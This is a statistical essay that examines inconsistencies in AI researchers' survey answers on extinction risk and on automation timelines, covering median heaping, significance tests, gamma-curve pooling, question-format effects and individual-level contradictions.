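The broad question asks how likely it is that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. The loss-of-control question asks about the same outcome but replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question, which AI Impacts introduced in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the broad question. Each respondent sees one of the three at the end of the questionnaire. In 2023, about half got the broad question and about a quarter got each of the others.

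Both of the narrower events are nested in the broad one, so a coherent person can't give either of them a higher probability.

Nearly all respondents also answer the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The worst of its five outcomes is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts and, for 2024, Portfolio.hu. The 2022 medians for the extinction questions come from Katja Grace's first report on that round.

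| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| Broad | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Broad | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| All three wordings pooled | 2024 | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |
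| "Extremely bad", given HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad", given HLMI | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The 100-year question had a lower mean than the broad question, as a narrower question should. The difference was 1.8 points, which puts about a ninth of the total risk after 2123. The loss-of-control question is also narrower than the broad one, but it had a higher median in both rounds and a higher mean in 2023.

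### How four points can double a median

People estimating the probability of something this uncertain mostly choose round numbers, so many answer exactly 5% or 10% and hardly anybody answers 7%.

Heaping means that a few changed answers can move the median a lot. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, so if almost no one answers between 5% and 10%, it can jump from one to the other. If 53 of 100 respondents say 5% or less and 47 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If four people then switch from 5% to 10%, the split becomes 49 to 51 and the median doubles to 10%.

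In the 2023 survey, 51% of the 661 people in the loss-of-control group, or about 337, gave at least 10%. If about seven of them had chosen 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. After the 2022 survey, Grace wrote that the odd result might just reflect different people answering the two questions and a median close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

The 100-year question had the opposite effect, with 41% of answers at 10% or more, compared with 47% for the broad question. This six-point difference is larger than the four-point difference between the broad and loss-of-control questions. But both 41% and 47% are below half, so the median stayed at 5%. Anyone who looked only at the medians would conclude that the deadline made no difference and that naming loss of control doubled the estimated risk.

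*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a blog post by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, makes the same point about heaping and puts the "real" median nearer 8%. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Suppose people who say 5% hold views spread evenly between 2.5% and 7.5%, people who say 10% hold views spread evenly between 7.5% and 15%, and each heap contains a fifth of the respondents. The median would then be just under 7% for the broad question and just under 8% for loss of control, a gap of about one percentage point instead of five. The sizes of the heaps are guesses, but the gap would stay small with any reasonable choice.

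Heaping also makes a small wording error in the paper matter. Grace and colleagues write in their abstract that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave "at least a 10% chance" to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the section on the extinction questions, they describe 41%, 47% and 51% as the shares that estimated a "greater than 10% chance". Because so many people answered exactly 10%, the share who gave at least 10% could be very different from the share who gave more. "At least" must be right, because the median answer in the loss-of-control group was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of that group had given more than 10%.

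### Is the difference more than chance?

Since the medians exaggerate the gap, a better test compares the shares that gave at least 10%. If the two wordings made no difference, both groups would be samples from one population in which about 48.3% answer that way. The difference between the shares, divided by its standard error, is

z = (0.51 − 0.47) / √(0.483 × 0.517 × (1/1,321 + 1/661)) = 0.04 / 0.0238 ≈ 1.7

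By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, which would happen by chance no more than 5% of the time. A z of 1.7 is therefore not statistically significant. If the two groups held the same views, chance would still produce a difference of four points or more, in either direction, about 9% of the time.

The result is borderline and sensitive to details. The published shares are rounded to whole percentages, so the unrounded difference could be anywhere from about three to five points, and z from 1.3 to 2.1. One could also argue for a one-sided test that counts only differences in the incoherent direction, because a lower share for the loss-of-control question wouldn't have been surprising. That would halve the p-value from 9% to a little under 5%. But it's easy to argue for such a test after seeing the result, and I would be reluctant to rely on it for anything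 important.

The means give stronger evidence. The loss-of-control group's mean was 3.2 points higher, and the standard error of that difference depends on how widely individual answers were spread. Grace and colleagues draw the standard errors as bars on a chart, but the published shares and means are enough to set an upper limit. The spread would be widest if everyone who gave less than 10% had answered 0%, and everyone else had answered either exactly 10% or 100%. To produce the published means, about 13% of the broad group and 16% of the loss-of-control group would have to be certain of catastrophe. Even in that absurd case, the standard error would be about 1.64 points and z would be

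3.2 / 1.64 ≈ 1.95

which is practically at the threshold. With a standard deviation of 25 points in both groups, which is still generous for answers that average less than 20%, the standard error is 1.19 and z is about 2.7. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

The two tests point in the same direction, but the strength of the evidence differs because the comparison of shares ignores how far above 10% people's answers were. If 4% of a group move from 5% to 10%, its mean rises by only 0.2 points. The other 3 points of the difference most likely come from people who gave high probabilities. The median doubled because answers cluster at 5% and 10%.

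Both tests are also too lenient, because they check only whether the answers to the two questions could be equal. Coherent answers would be equal only if loss of control were the sole way AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Researchers evidently worry about other ways. In 2023, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Concern isn't the same as a probability of extinction, but it would be strange to worry about engineered viruses and give them no share of the risk. If other causes made up a fifth of the 16.2%, the loss-of-control mean should have been about 13%, but it was 19.4%.

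Some respondents may have had a defensible reason for their higher answers. They could have read the phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a premise and estimated the probability of extinction if nobody can control these systems. That conditional probability can be much higher than the probability of extinction from AI in general. The published results don't show how many people read the question this way. Naming a cause can also make an event seem more probable to people who read the question as intended.

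### The 2024 round

The broad question's median doubled in a year, reaching 10% in December 2024, the same as the loss-of-control median in the two previous rounds. The mean rose by about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%, which is a much better description of how far opinion moved.

The medians would still be reversed only if the loss-of-control median had risen above 10%, which would require at least half of that group to give more than 10%. This seems unlikely, because only 51% of respondents across all three wordings gave 10% or more, and many of them probably gave exactly 10%. The most visible form of the inconsistency has therefore probably disappeared. This could have happened without anyone becoming more coherent, because it only required a few more people in the broad group to choose 10% over 5%.

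Portfolio.hu gives separate results only for the broad question, but its pooled mean of 18.2% allows a rough check on the other two. Suppose AI Impacts again assigned half of the respondents to the broad question and a quarter to each of the others. Since the broad group averaged 18.3%, the other two groups together must have averaged about 18.1%. If neither of them exceeded the broad mean, as coherence requires, then both must have been within about a point of it. That could have happened, but it would mean that adding a 100-year deadline hardly reduced the answers. If the deadline instead lowered the mean by 1.8 points, as it did in 2023, the loss-of-control mean was

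2 × 18.1% − 16.5% = 19.7%

and still higher than the broad mean, though by less than half as much as before. This is an inference from rounded figures and an assumed split, so it doesn't establish that the reversal persisted. It does show that the new median is no reason to think the problem has gone away.

### "Extremely bad" outcomes

The 2023 answers contain a second mismatch, which sampling error can't explain. On the broad question, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. On the question about the effects of HLMI, only 38% gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes, and the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the broad question. But "extremely bad" should be the wider category, because it includes extinction by definition and can also cover other catastrophes, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

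The questions differ in three respects: one assumes HLMI, one makes people divide 100% among five outcomes, and only one mentions disempowerment.

Assuming HLMI makes the mismatch worse, because most people would expect more powerful machines to be more dangerous. Treat the group as if it were one person who gives HLMI a 90% chance of ever existing, and suppose that every AI catastrophe counts as "extremely bad". The two means then require

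16.2% = 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × *x*

which makes *x*, the chance of catastrophe if HLMI never arrives, 81%. This isn't strictly impossible, since a weaker AI might destroy humanity before anyone can build HLMI. But hardly anybody can believe that AI is nine times as dangerous if it never reaches human level.

The five-way split is a better candidate explanation. Both questions had a median of 5%, so the gap in the means comes largely from the higher answers. Someone who would answer 60% to a question about extinction alone might give a lower answer when they see the other outcomes and have to divide the remaining 40% among them. Seeing good outcomes listed also reminds pessimists that things might go well, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. But a tendency to spread the 100% evenly would raise the probability of the worst outcome, because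 an even split gives each outcome 20%, which is more than most people gave to the worst one.

Having people divide 100% among outcomes can't be the whole explanation either. In 2022, when the survey used that format with the same five outcomes, 48% of people gave "extremely bad" at least 10%. The broad question's median was 5% that year, so the share of its respondents who gave 10% or more can't have been much above 48%. The 2022 comparison is imprecise because only 149 people answered the broad question, but the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9% in 2023 with no change in the format. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questionnaire that year. By the time people reached the extinction question at the end, many had rated a list of worrying scenarios or read an argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous, and this may have raised their answers.

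The missing word "disempowerment" could explain much of the gap. Respondents gave "on balance bad" outcomes a mean of 18%. If 7 of those 18 points belong to futures in which humans survive without any power, the two means agree. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that the answers would also be consistent if some people thought severe disempowerment was good. Some people probably would gladly let wise machines run the world, but there would have to be many of them to produce this gap alone.

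Grace and colleagues instead take the closeness of the answers as a hint that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. The medians fit this reading, but the means don't, because the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, which is too high to be part of a 9% risk of extremely bad outcomes. More likely, having to split probability among several outcomes kept the highest answers down, and some respondents didn't count disempowerment as "extremely bad".

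### "Mostly consistent" or a "direct contradiction"?

Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the extinction questions as "mostly consistent", with medians of 5% or 10%. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts also says that all four questions "got similar answers". Mowshowitz called the same figures "a direct contradiction". He wondered whether people had committed the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific scenario seems more likely than a general one that includes it, or whether the mention of losing control had made them think about the risk for the first time.

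They are partly talking about different things. AI Impacts wants to know whether researchers regard extinction from AI as a negligible possibility, and the answers to the four questions are consistent on that point, since none of the medians is below 5%. The median is also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts calculated that the median would still be 5% if the least worried 5% of people had abandoned the survey and another 5% had skipped the extinction question. The 10% median for loss of control is less robust, since changing about seven answers could have lowered it.

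"Similar" is harder to defend for the means, which range from 9% to 19.4% in the same year. It also doesn't address Mowshowitz's complaint, which is about the order of the answers. Two estimates can be close and still contradict each other if the broader event gets the lower probability. But "direct contradiction" suggests that somebody held both views, and no respondent saw more than one of the three extinction wordings.

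Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that other critics object to asking about extinction this way at all, because they say the framing promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. If so, the framing could have raised the answers to all three extinction questions. This can't easily explain why the loss-of-control question got higher answers than the broad question, because both mention extinction and disempowerment in the same words. It fits the low answers for "extremely bad" outcomes better, since that question mentions extinction only as an example of one of five outcomes.

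The choice of wording can affect later research. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey's extinction question and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered the broad version in 2023. Those researchers' median was 5%. If the paper had instead used the 661 researchers who answered the loss-of-control version, their median would have been 10%, the same figure as in its title.

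## Can coherent people produce contradictory group figures?

Most of the published conflicts, including the one between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), are between answers from groups that each saw only one of the questions. A group's figures can break some rules of probability even when every member obeys them. Other rules hold for the group whenever every member obeys them, so if the group breaks one of those, at least one member must be incoherent.

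### Order survives averaging

If everyone in a group gives an electrical fire no higher a probability than a fire of any kind, then each person's probability for any fire minus their probability for an electrical fire is zero or more. The average of these differences is also zero or more, so the group's mean for an electrical fire can't exceed its mean for any fire.

The median for the narrower event can't be higher than the median for the broader one, and the same is true of any other quantile, such as the 85th percentile (the value that 85% of answers don't exceed). Everyone who gives an electrical fire a probability of at least 10% also gives any fire at least 10%, so at least as many people reach 10% on the broader question. This holds for every other threshold too.

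The rule also applies when people are randomly assigned to two groups that each answer one question. If answers to the narrower question are higher by more than sampling error can explain, some people in the surveyed population would give the narrower event a higher number than the broader one if AI Impacts asked them both questions separately.

The size of the reversal gives a minimum for the share of researchers whose answers would be incoherent. In 2023, 51% of responses put extinction from loss of control at 10% or more, and 47% put extinction from AI of any kind that high. If that difference isn't chance, at least 4% of researchers would put the narrower event at 10% or more and the broader one below 10%. The true share could be much larger, because coherent researchers who give the narrower event a lower probability can offset the incoherent ones. If 20% of researchers would put the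 broader event at 10% or more and the narrower one below 10%, 24% would have to do the reverse to produce the same difference.

Group figures in the right order don't show that each person's answers are consistent. If one person gives an electrical fire an 8% chance and a fire of any kind 2%, while another gives 1% and 20%, the means are 4.5% and 11%. These are in the right order even though the first person's answers contradict each other.

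AI Impacts applies the ordering rule to all three extinction wordings. It argues that since each group's median is at least 5%, the whole population's median for total risk must also be at least 5%. That is valid if respondents are coherent. But the loss-of-control group had a median of 10%, so the same reasoning would put the median for AI risk of any kind at 10% or more. The group that was asked about AI risk of any kind had a median of 5%. The 5% figure is safe because it comes directly from answers to the broad question, not from an inference based on the other groups.

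### Sums and products

Each respondent's five answers about the long-run effects of HLMI add up to 100%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports medians of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% for the 2016 round, but these add up to 80%.

Group figures can contradict each other even when each person's answers are consistent. A few people who give an outcome a very high probability raise its mean but hardly affect its median, so the medians can add up to less than 100%. The means still add up to 100%, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

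Multiplication fails for means as well. Here are three invented respondents, all coherent, who estimate the chance that HLMI ever arrives and the chance of disaster if it does:

| | HLMI arrives | Disaster, if it arrives | Disaster from HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Carla | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| **Median** | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| **Mean** | 50% | 50% | 14.3% |

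The product of the medians is 25%, but the median of the products is 9%. Someone who saw only the medians could accuse the group of badly underestimating the risk. The product of the means is also 25%, but the mean of the products is 14.3%, because the people who think HLMI is likely are the ones who think it is safe. Multiplying means works only if people's views on the steps are uncorrelated.

The extinction answers and the "extremely bad" answers conflict even without multiplying the 9% mean for "extremely bad" outcomes by an average chance of HLMI, which would be risky. A coherent person's probability that HLMI arrives and the result is extremely bad can't exceed their probability of an extremely bad result given HLMI. Futures with HLMI can therefore contribute at most 9 points to the 16.2% mean for extinction or disempowerment, provided that every such catastrophe counts as "extremely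 bad". At least 7.2 points would have to come from futures without HLMI. If respondents on average gave those futures a 10% chance, they would need to expect catastrophe in at least 72% of them, which is hardly more believable than the 81% that simple multiplication gives.

### A whole dated after all its parts

A coherent person can't give a higher probability to AI achieving a whole by a given year than to it achieving any one of the parts by then. Averaging preserves this order, so the averaged probability curves of a coherent group follow the same rule.

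The whole can come much later than the parts, though, even if nobody is unsure about anything. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla are each certain when machines will be able to do three jobs:

| | Truck driver | Surgeon | AI researcher | All three jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2030 | 2040 | 2090 | 2090 |
| Ben | 2030 | 2090 | 2040 | 2090 |
| Carla | 2090 | 2030 | 2040 | 2090 |
| **Median** | 2030 | 2040 | 2040 | 2090 |

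All three expect full automation in 2090, but no single job has a median later than 2040. They disagree only about which job will be automated last. Real respondents also named very different occupations as likely to be among the last. A pooled FAOL date decades after the dates for surgeons and AI researchers is therefore no sign that individual respondents were incoherent.

Disagreement of this kind can't explain why the date for HLMI is earlier than the date for automating surgeons' work, because HLMI includes that work. It also can't explain why HLMI is dated before FAOL, if HLMI really includes every occupation. Either the respondents are incoherent, they read the questions differently, or something went wrong in turning their answers into the published dates.

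### From three answers to a date

The published dates depend on the gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's three answers before averaging.

A gamma curve gives the probability that the milestone has arrived within *t* years as

F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫ *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to *t*/θ

The constant Γ(*k*) makes the curve level off at 100%. *k* sets the curve's shape, and θ stretches it in time. The fitting program searches for the *k* and θ that minimize the squared distances between the curve and the three answers.

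A hypothetical respondent might give FAOL no chance within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. The best-fitting gamma curve has *k* slightly above 2 and θ of about 82 years. It fits well, giving 0.4%, 1.8% and 10% at the three dates, and reaches 50% after about 150 years, in 2173.

The date of 2173 comes mostly from the choice of curve, because the respondent said nothing about any year after 2073. A lognormal curve, another common choice, fits the three answers equally well but takes more than 200 years to reach 50%. Someone with the same three answers might instead expect a breakthrough in 2080.

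This respondent isn't an extreme case, since the median answers about FAOL in the fixed-years format in 2023 were 0%, 2% and 10%, according to Adamczewski. The mean probability in that format was only 24.7% at 50 years, the last date in the question. The average curve for this half of the FAOL group therefore has to rise from about 25% to 50% with no answers to constrain it. HLMI doesn't have this problem, because its mean had already reached 54.6% at 40 years.

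Averaging the curves can also produce a 50% date that no respondent holds. Suppose a colleague of the invented respondent gives FAOL a 90% chance within 50 years. Their average is 50%, so their pooled 50% date is 2073, although neither gives FAOL a 50% chance by then. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real data for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster of FAOL forecasts near 0% and another near 100%. The pooled 50% date therefore reflects the balance between these two groups more than what a typical researcher believes.

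Averaging people's dates would be worse than averaging their probabilities. Grace and colleagues record "never" as 100,000,000 years, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Three "never" answers among about 390 people are enough to produce that mean. When the team averages probabilities, someone who says "never" contributes 0% in every year that matters, and the exact number used for "never" made no difference to the results.

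### The gap in the raw answers

The answers themselves can show whether the curves created the gap between HLMI and FAOL. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents name the year for a 50% chance directly, so no extrapolation is needed. The 85th percentile for HLMI was 50 years, so at least 85% of the respondents asked about HLMI expected a 50% chance of it within 50 years. The median for FAOL was 70 years, so at most half of those asked about FAOL expected a 50% chance of it within 50 years.

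If HLMI implies FAOL, the threshold argument now shows that at least 35% of researchers, give or take a few points of sampling error, would date HLMI within 50 years and FAOL later than that. This minimum doesn't depend on a curve or pooling. It also doesn't depend on an assumption about how everyone else would have answered, as did an earlier estimate that more than 60% must have misread the FAOL question.

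The fixed-years answers support the same conclusion. The mean probability given for within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If about half of the 774 people in the FAOL group answered in this format, that difference is more than nine standard errors, even if the answers were as spread out as those means allow.

### Other curves and other averages

Adamczewski examined how well the gamma curves fit respondents' answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. He found that the typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In those cases, the curve often matched two answers and missed the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The fitting method gives equal weight to a five-point error near 99% and one near 50%,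 although the error near 99% changes the odds far more.

He then refitted the data in several ways. He used a measure of error that penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, tried other standard curves such as the Weibull, and built flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's answers. The pooled forecast hardly changed in any of them. He says he doesn't fully understand why, but it may be because most of the original fits were good enough.

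His flexible curves remove the mismatch with what people said, but they still rely on a guess about what happens after 50 years, where there are no answers.

The way of averaging matters more. Adamczewski prefers the median of the curves in each year. For every milestone he charted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. For example, if seven of ten people are certain that a milestone will arrive within 50 years and the other three think it will take a thousand, the median reaches 100% after 50 years while the mean stays at 70% for centuries. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to the difference between 1% and 0.1%. It fails here because many individual curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single zero can make the pooled figure zero.

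| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

A minority of respondents can greatly delay the date when the pooled FAOL forecast reaches 80%. With mean pooling, the forecast can't reach 80% until some of the most sceptical respondents' curves have risen too, which takes until 2843. Even the 50% date isn't exact, since Adamczewski gets 2110 with essentially the same method that gave Grace and colleagues 2116.

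His last row pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL, resampling the smaller FAOL group so that both count equally. He argues that people will remember a single number whatever the survey team does, and that at present they nearly always pick HLMI. Of 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey, six reported only the HLMI forecast, none reported only FAOL, one reported both, and the rest reported neither. He also points out that the team already merges the two answer formats, so anyone who objects in principle to merging different framings should object to that as well.

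That's a fair defense of merging the questions, but merging them doesn't resolve the inconsistency. When Adamczewski kept the two questions apart and used his preferred curves and the median, the forecasts were still very different. The 2073 date is a compromise between them, and is a good estimate only if the HLMI answers are too early by about as much as the FAOL answers are too late. He has moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence in using the median. His code is public, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* invites other people to run their own analyses with it.

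### The effect of the answer format

The survey also contains a conflict between answers about exactly the same event that differ only in form. In 2023, the pooled wait for HLMI was 17 years when respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the formats as logically equivalent but notes that respondents don't treat them that way. Earlier forecasting research had found similar differences but gave no clear guidance on which format is more accurate, so the team averaged the two. In a regression on the 2016 data that controlled for region, seniority and other characteristics, predicted waits for HLMI were about 29% shorter with fixed probabilities. The uncertainty was large, and the data were consistent with anything from 1% to 49%.

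The raw medians from 2023 allow a comparison between the format effect and the gap between HLMI and FAOL:

| Years until the median respondent gives | a 10% chance | a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 5 | 20 |
| HLMI, fixed years | 10 | 40 |
| FAOL, fixed probabilities | 40 | 70 |
| FAOL, fixed years | 50 | more than 50 |

Switching question formats doubles the predicted wait for HLMI but adds only a quarter to the wait for a 10% chance of FAOL. Asking about FAOL instead of HLMI multiplies the wait by five or eight at 10%, and by three and a half at 50% where both answers are available. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is therefore considerably larger than the format effect. The format can't have caused this gap, because about half of each group answered in each format.

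The format effect shows that not all of these answers come from coherent people. When asked about retail salespeople with fixed probabilities, at least 85% of respondents expected an even chance of automation within 20 years. With fixed years, a quarter of respondents gave automation within 20 years a probability of 30% or less, so at most 75% can have given it 50% or more. At least one researcher in ten would therefore contradict themselves about the same job and the same date if asked both ways, and the meaning of "task" or "occupation" can't explain that.

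### How much could be artefact?

In the fixed-probabilities format, the median date for an even chance of FAOL was 50 years after the median date for an even chance of HLMI, compared with a gap of 69 years in the pooled forecasts. Curve fitting, averaging and mixing formats may therefore account for about 20 years of the gap. This estimate is rough because a difference between medians and a difference between pooled dates measure slightly different things. The conflict would remain even without this processing.

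The date for surgeons is less secure. It was only a few years later than the date for HLMI, and fitted curves can cross even when the underlying answers are in the right order. The fixed-years questions also stop at 40 years for HLMI and 50 for jobs. Since two analyses of FAOL by nearly the same method differ by six years, the processing might explain the whole conflict over surgeons. The anonymised answers could show whether it does, because both questions ask for a probability within 10 and within 20 years. If fewer people give a high probability within 20 years for surgeons than for HLMI, the conflict is in the answers. The conflict over AI researchers is larger, so curve fitting is a less likely explanation for it.

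The extinction questions involve no fitted curves because respondents simply state a probability. The only artefacts to worry about are chance and the bunching of answers at 5% and 10%, and bunching explains most of the jump in the median. The higher mean for loss of control is harder to dismiss. Even if it is real, though, the more alarming of the two famous contradictions requires only about 4% of researchers to have held incoherent views in 2023, compared with at least 35% for the one between HLMI and FAOL.

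## How often does one respondent contradict himself or herself?

The minimum shares of 4% and 35% are inferences about what researchers would do if they got both questions. Some people did answer two or more related questions, so their contradictions can be observed directly. How often they contradicted themselves depends heavily on which check is used. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), about 7.5% of the people who dated milestones gave at least one probability that fell over time. In Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), roughly one expert in ten left an impossible set of forecasts uncorrected, and more than a third of respondents from the general public gave an impossible set.

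### Probabilities that fall over time

In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues checked 17,793 sets of three answers, from 2,752 people, against the rule that a milestone's probability can't fall over time. They removed 555 sets, from 206 people, that broke it. (Another passage in their appendix gives 196 people.) In 2022 they removed 92 of 5,218 sets, from 38 of 711 people.

The 555 errors in 2023 came from 206 people, who got nearly three questions wrong each on average. The average respondent answered between six and seven of these questions, so if everybody had been equally likely to slip, the errors would have come from about 500 people. This looks more like a misunderstanding of the question than carelessness.

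A second group of removed answers suggests what the misunderstanding was. Grace and colleagues also dropped 117 sets, from 67 people, in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people apparently thought they had to divide 100% among three periods. Two invented examples show what happens when someone reads the fixed-years format that way:

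| | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early milestone, as written | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Early milestone, as meant | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Late milestone, as written | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Late milestone, as meant | 10% | 40% | 100% |

In both cases, the person's beliefs are coherent but written down in the wrong form. The filter catches the first answer because its probabilities fall, but misses the second unless the same person gave falling probabilities in answer to another question.

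Both outcomes make the pooled forecasts later. Removing the first answer excludes someone who expected the milestone soon, and keeping the second makes a milestone look further away than the respondent meant. This could partly explain why the fixed-years format produces later dates, but probably only a little, because even if all 206 people had answered in that format, they would be only about 15% of its respondents. However, the number of misreadings that passed the filter is unknown.

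Removing the 555 sets of answers, 3.1% of the total, hardly affects the published dates. If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) lost the same share as other milestones, restoring the missing answers could move its pooled probability in 2047 from 50% to between 48.4% and 51.6%. At either extreme, the 50% date would shift by roughly a year. The curve for full automation of labor (FAOL) is much flatter, so the same change could shift its date by several years, which is still small compared with the 69-year gap between the two dates.

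Respondents look more coherent in the analysis because Grace and colleagues removed every set of answers that broke the rule. The error rate is also low because the test is easy, since the three numbers belong to a single question. Contradictions between questions several pages apart are harder to notice, and no filter removed those. Nobody could break the rule in the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, because the software didn't accept invalid answers.

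### The same person on extinction and "extremely bad" outcomes

Nearly every respondent in 2023 answered both the question about "extremely bad" outcomes from HLMI and one of the three extinction questions. In their main text, Grace and colleagues compare these answers only at the group level, but the group figures are enough to calculate the minimum number of respondents whose two answers seem inconsistent.

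Of all respondents, 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. Among those who got the broad extinction question, 47% gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Because the survey assigned the wordings at random, about 38% of this group should also have given "extremely bad" outcomes at least 10%. So at least 9% of the group (47% minus 38%) must have put extinction at 10% or more and "extremely bad" outcomes below 10%. The same subtraction gives at least 13% for the loss-of-control wording and at least 3% for the 100-year wording. These minimums add up to about 225 people, or one in twelve.

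The true number is probably larger, since each person who did the opposite cancels out one person in this count. But not all of these people contradicted themselves, since some may not consider disempowerment "extremely bad" or may expect AI to destroy humanity before HLMI exists.

The anonymised answers would allow a direct count of people whose extinction figure is higher than their "extremely bad" figure. They could also help show whether naming loss of control raises people's answers. Some researchers are more pessimistic than others, and the loss-of-control group may have included more of them by chance. Each person gave an "extremely bad" figure before seeing any of the extinction wordings, so an analyst could use it to adjust for pessimism. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess, the adjustment would reduce the standard error of the difference between the two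 groups' means from about 1.19 percentage points to 0.85. A difference of 3.2 points would then be almost four standard errors from zero.

The same data allow a cleaner test for dates, one that needs no averaging or curve fitting. About 250 people gave dates for each of the narrower tasks, and roughly 60% of all respondents gave dates for HLMI, so about 150 people probably gave dates for both HLMI and a given task, such as proving publishable theorems. Because HLMI includes that task, anyone in this group who expects an even chance of HLMI in 20 years but an even chance of machine-proved theorems only in 30 years has contradicted themselves.

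### An overall forecast outside its own range

Karger and colleagues looked for contradictions much more systematically, but mostly not among AI researchers. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the US public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest were policy researchers at think tanks.

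Participants gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then forecast economic outcomes, such as annual GDP growth, for each scenario and overall. Because the three scenarios are meant to cover every case, the overall forecast has to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% in the three scenarios can't expect 5% overall.

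The team ran seven checks on the median forecasts, meaning the values that participants thought the outcome was equally likely to exceed or fall short of:

| Check | What triggers it | Is it a contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | The overall forecast differs from the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by probability, by more than five times its own size | Not necessarily |
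| Range | The overall forecast lies outside the scenario forecasts | Yes |
| Order | The moderate scenario doesn't fall between slow and rapid | No |
| Direction | Faster AI progress has the opposite effect to the one more than 85% of participants expect | No |
| Two dates | Faster progress has opposite effects in 2030 and 2050 | No |
| Size | The forecast is implausible, such as GDP growth above 30% | No |
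| Shares | Unemployment and three employment shares add up to more than 100% | Yes, if all four are shares of the same group |

A forecaster's overall median need not equal the weighted average of their medians for each scenario. The study's appendix gives the example of an invented forecaster who sees a 40% chance of rapid progress with growth of around 8%, and a 60% chance of slower progress with growth of around 2%. The weighted average is 4.4%, but the overall median is only about 2.6%, because more than half of the probability lies at the slow end. A forecaster who answers 2.6% is therefore coherent, but would fail a strict test that required the two figures to match.

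The version in the appendix is so lenient that it can catch little except typing errors. If the overall growth forecast is 2.5%, the weighted average would have to be above 15% or below −10% to trigger it. If the overall forecast is that 61% of adults will be in the labor force, the weighted average would have to exceed 366%.

Karger and colleagues emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers had triggered a check, explaining the check and listing the answers concerned. Recipients could correct mistakes or keep forecasts that reflected what they believed, and those who spent a lot of time on the review could get another $50. The team didn't contact members of the public. Afterwards it removed only the forecasts that still failed the range check, separately for each outcome and year.

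The charts in the appendix give the number of participants before and after this process. They leave out anyone who failed the range check for either 2030 or 2050, so the drop shows how many people still had a contradiction in at least one of the two years:

| Group | At the start | Left for GDP growth | Left for labor force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 (7% removed) | 60 (13%) |
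| AI experts | 52 | 47 (10%) | 47 (10%) |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 (8%) | 34 (11%) |
| General public | 401 | 261 (35%) | 226 (44%) |

The experts' rates count only the contradictions that remained after somebody had emailed them about the problem, so more experts may have contradicted themselves at first. Some probably never opened the email, and others may have read it and kept their numbers. The public had no such chance to revise their answers, so the table exaggerates how much more coherent the experts were.

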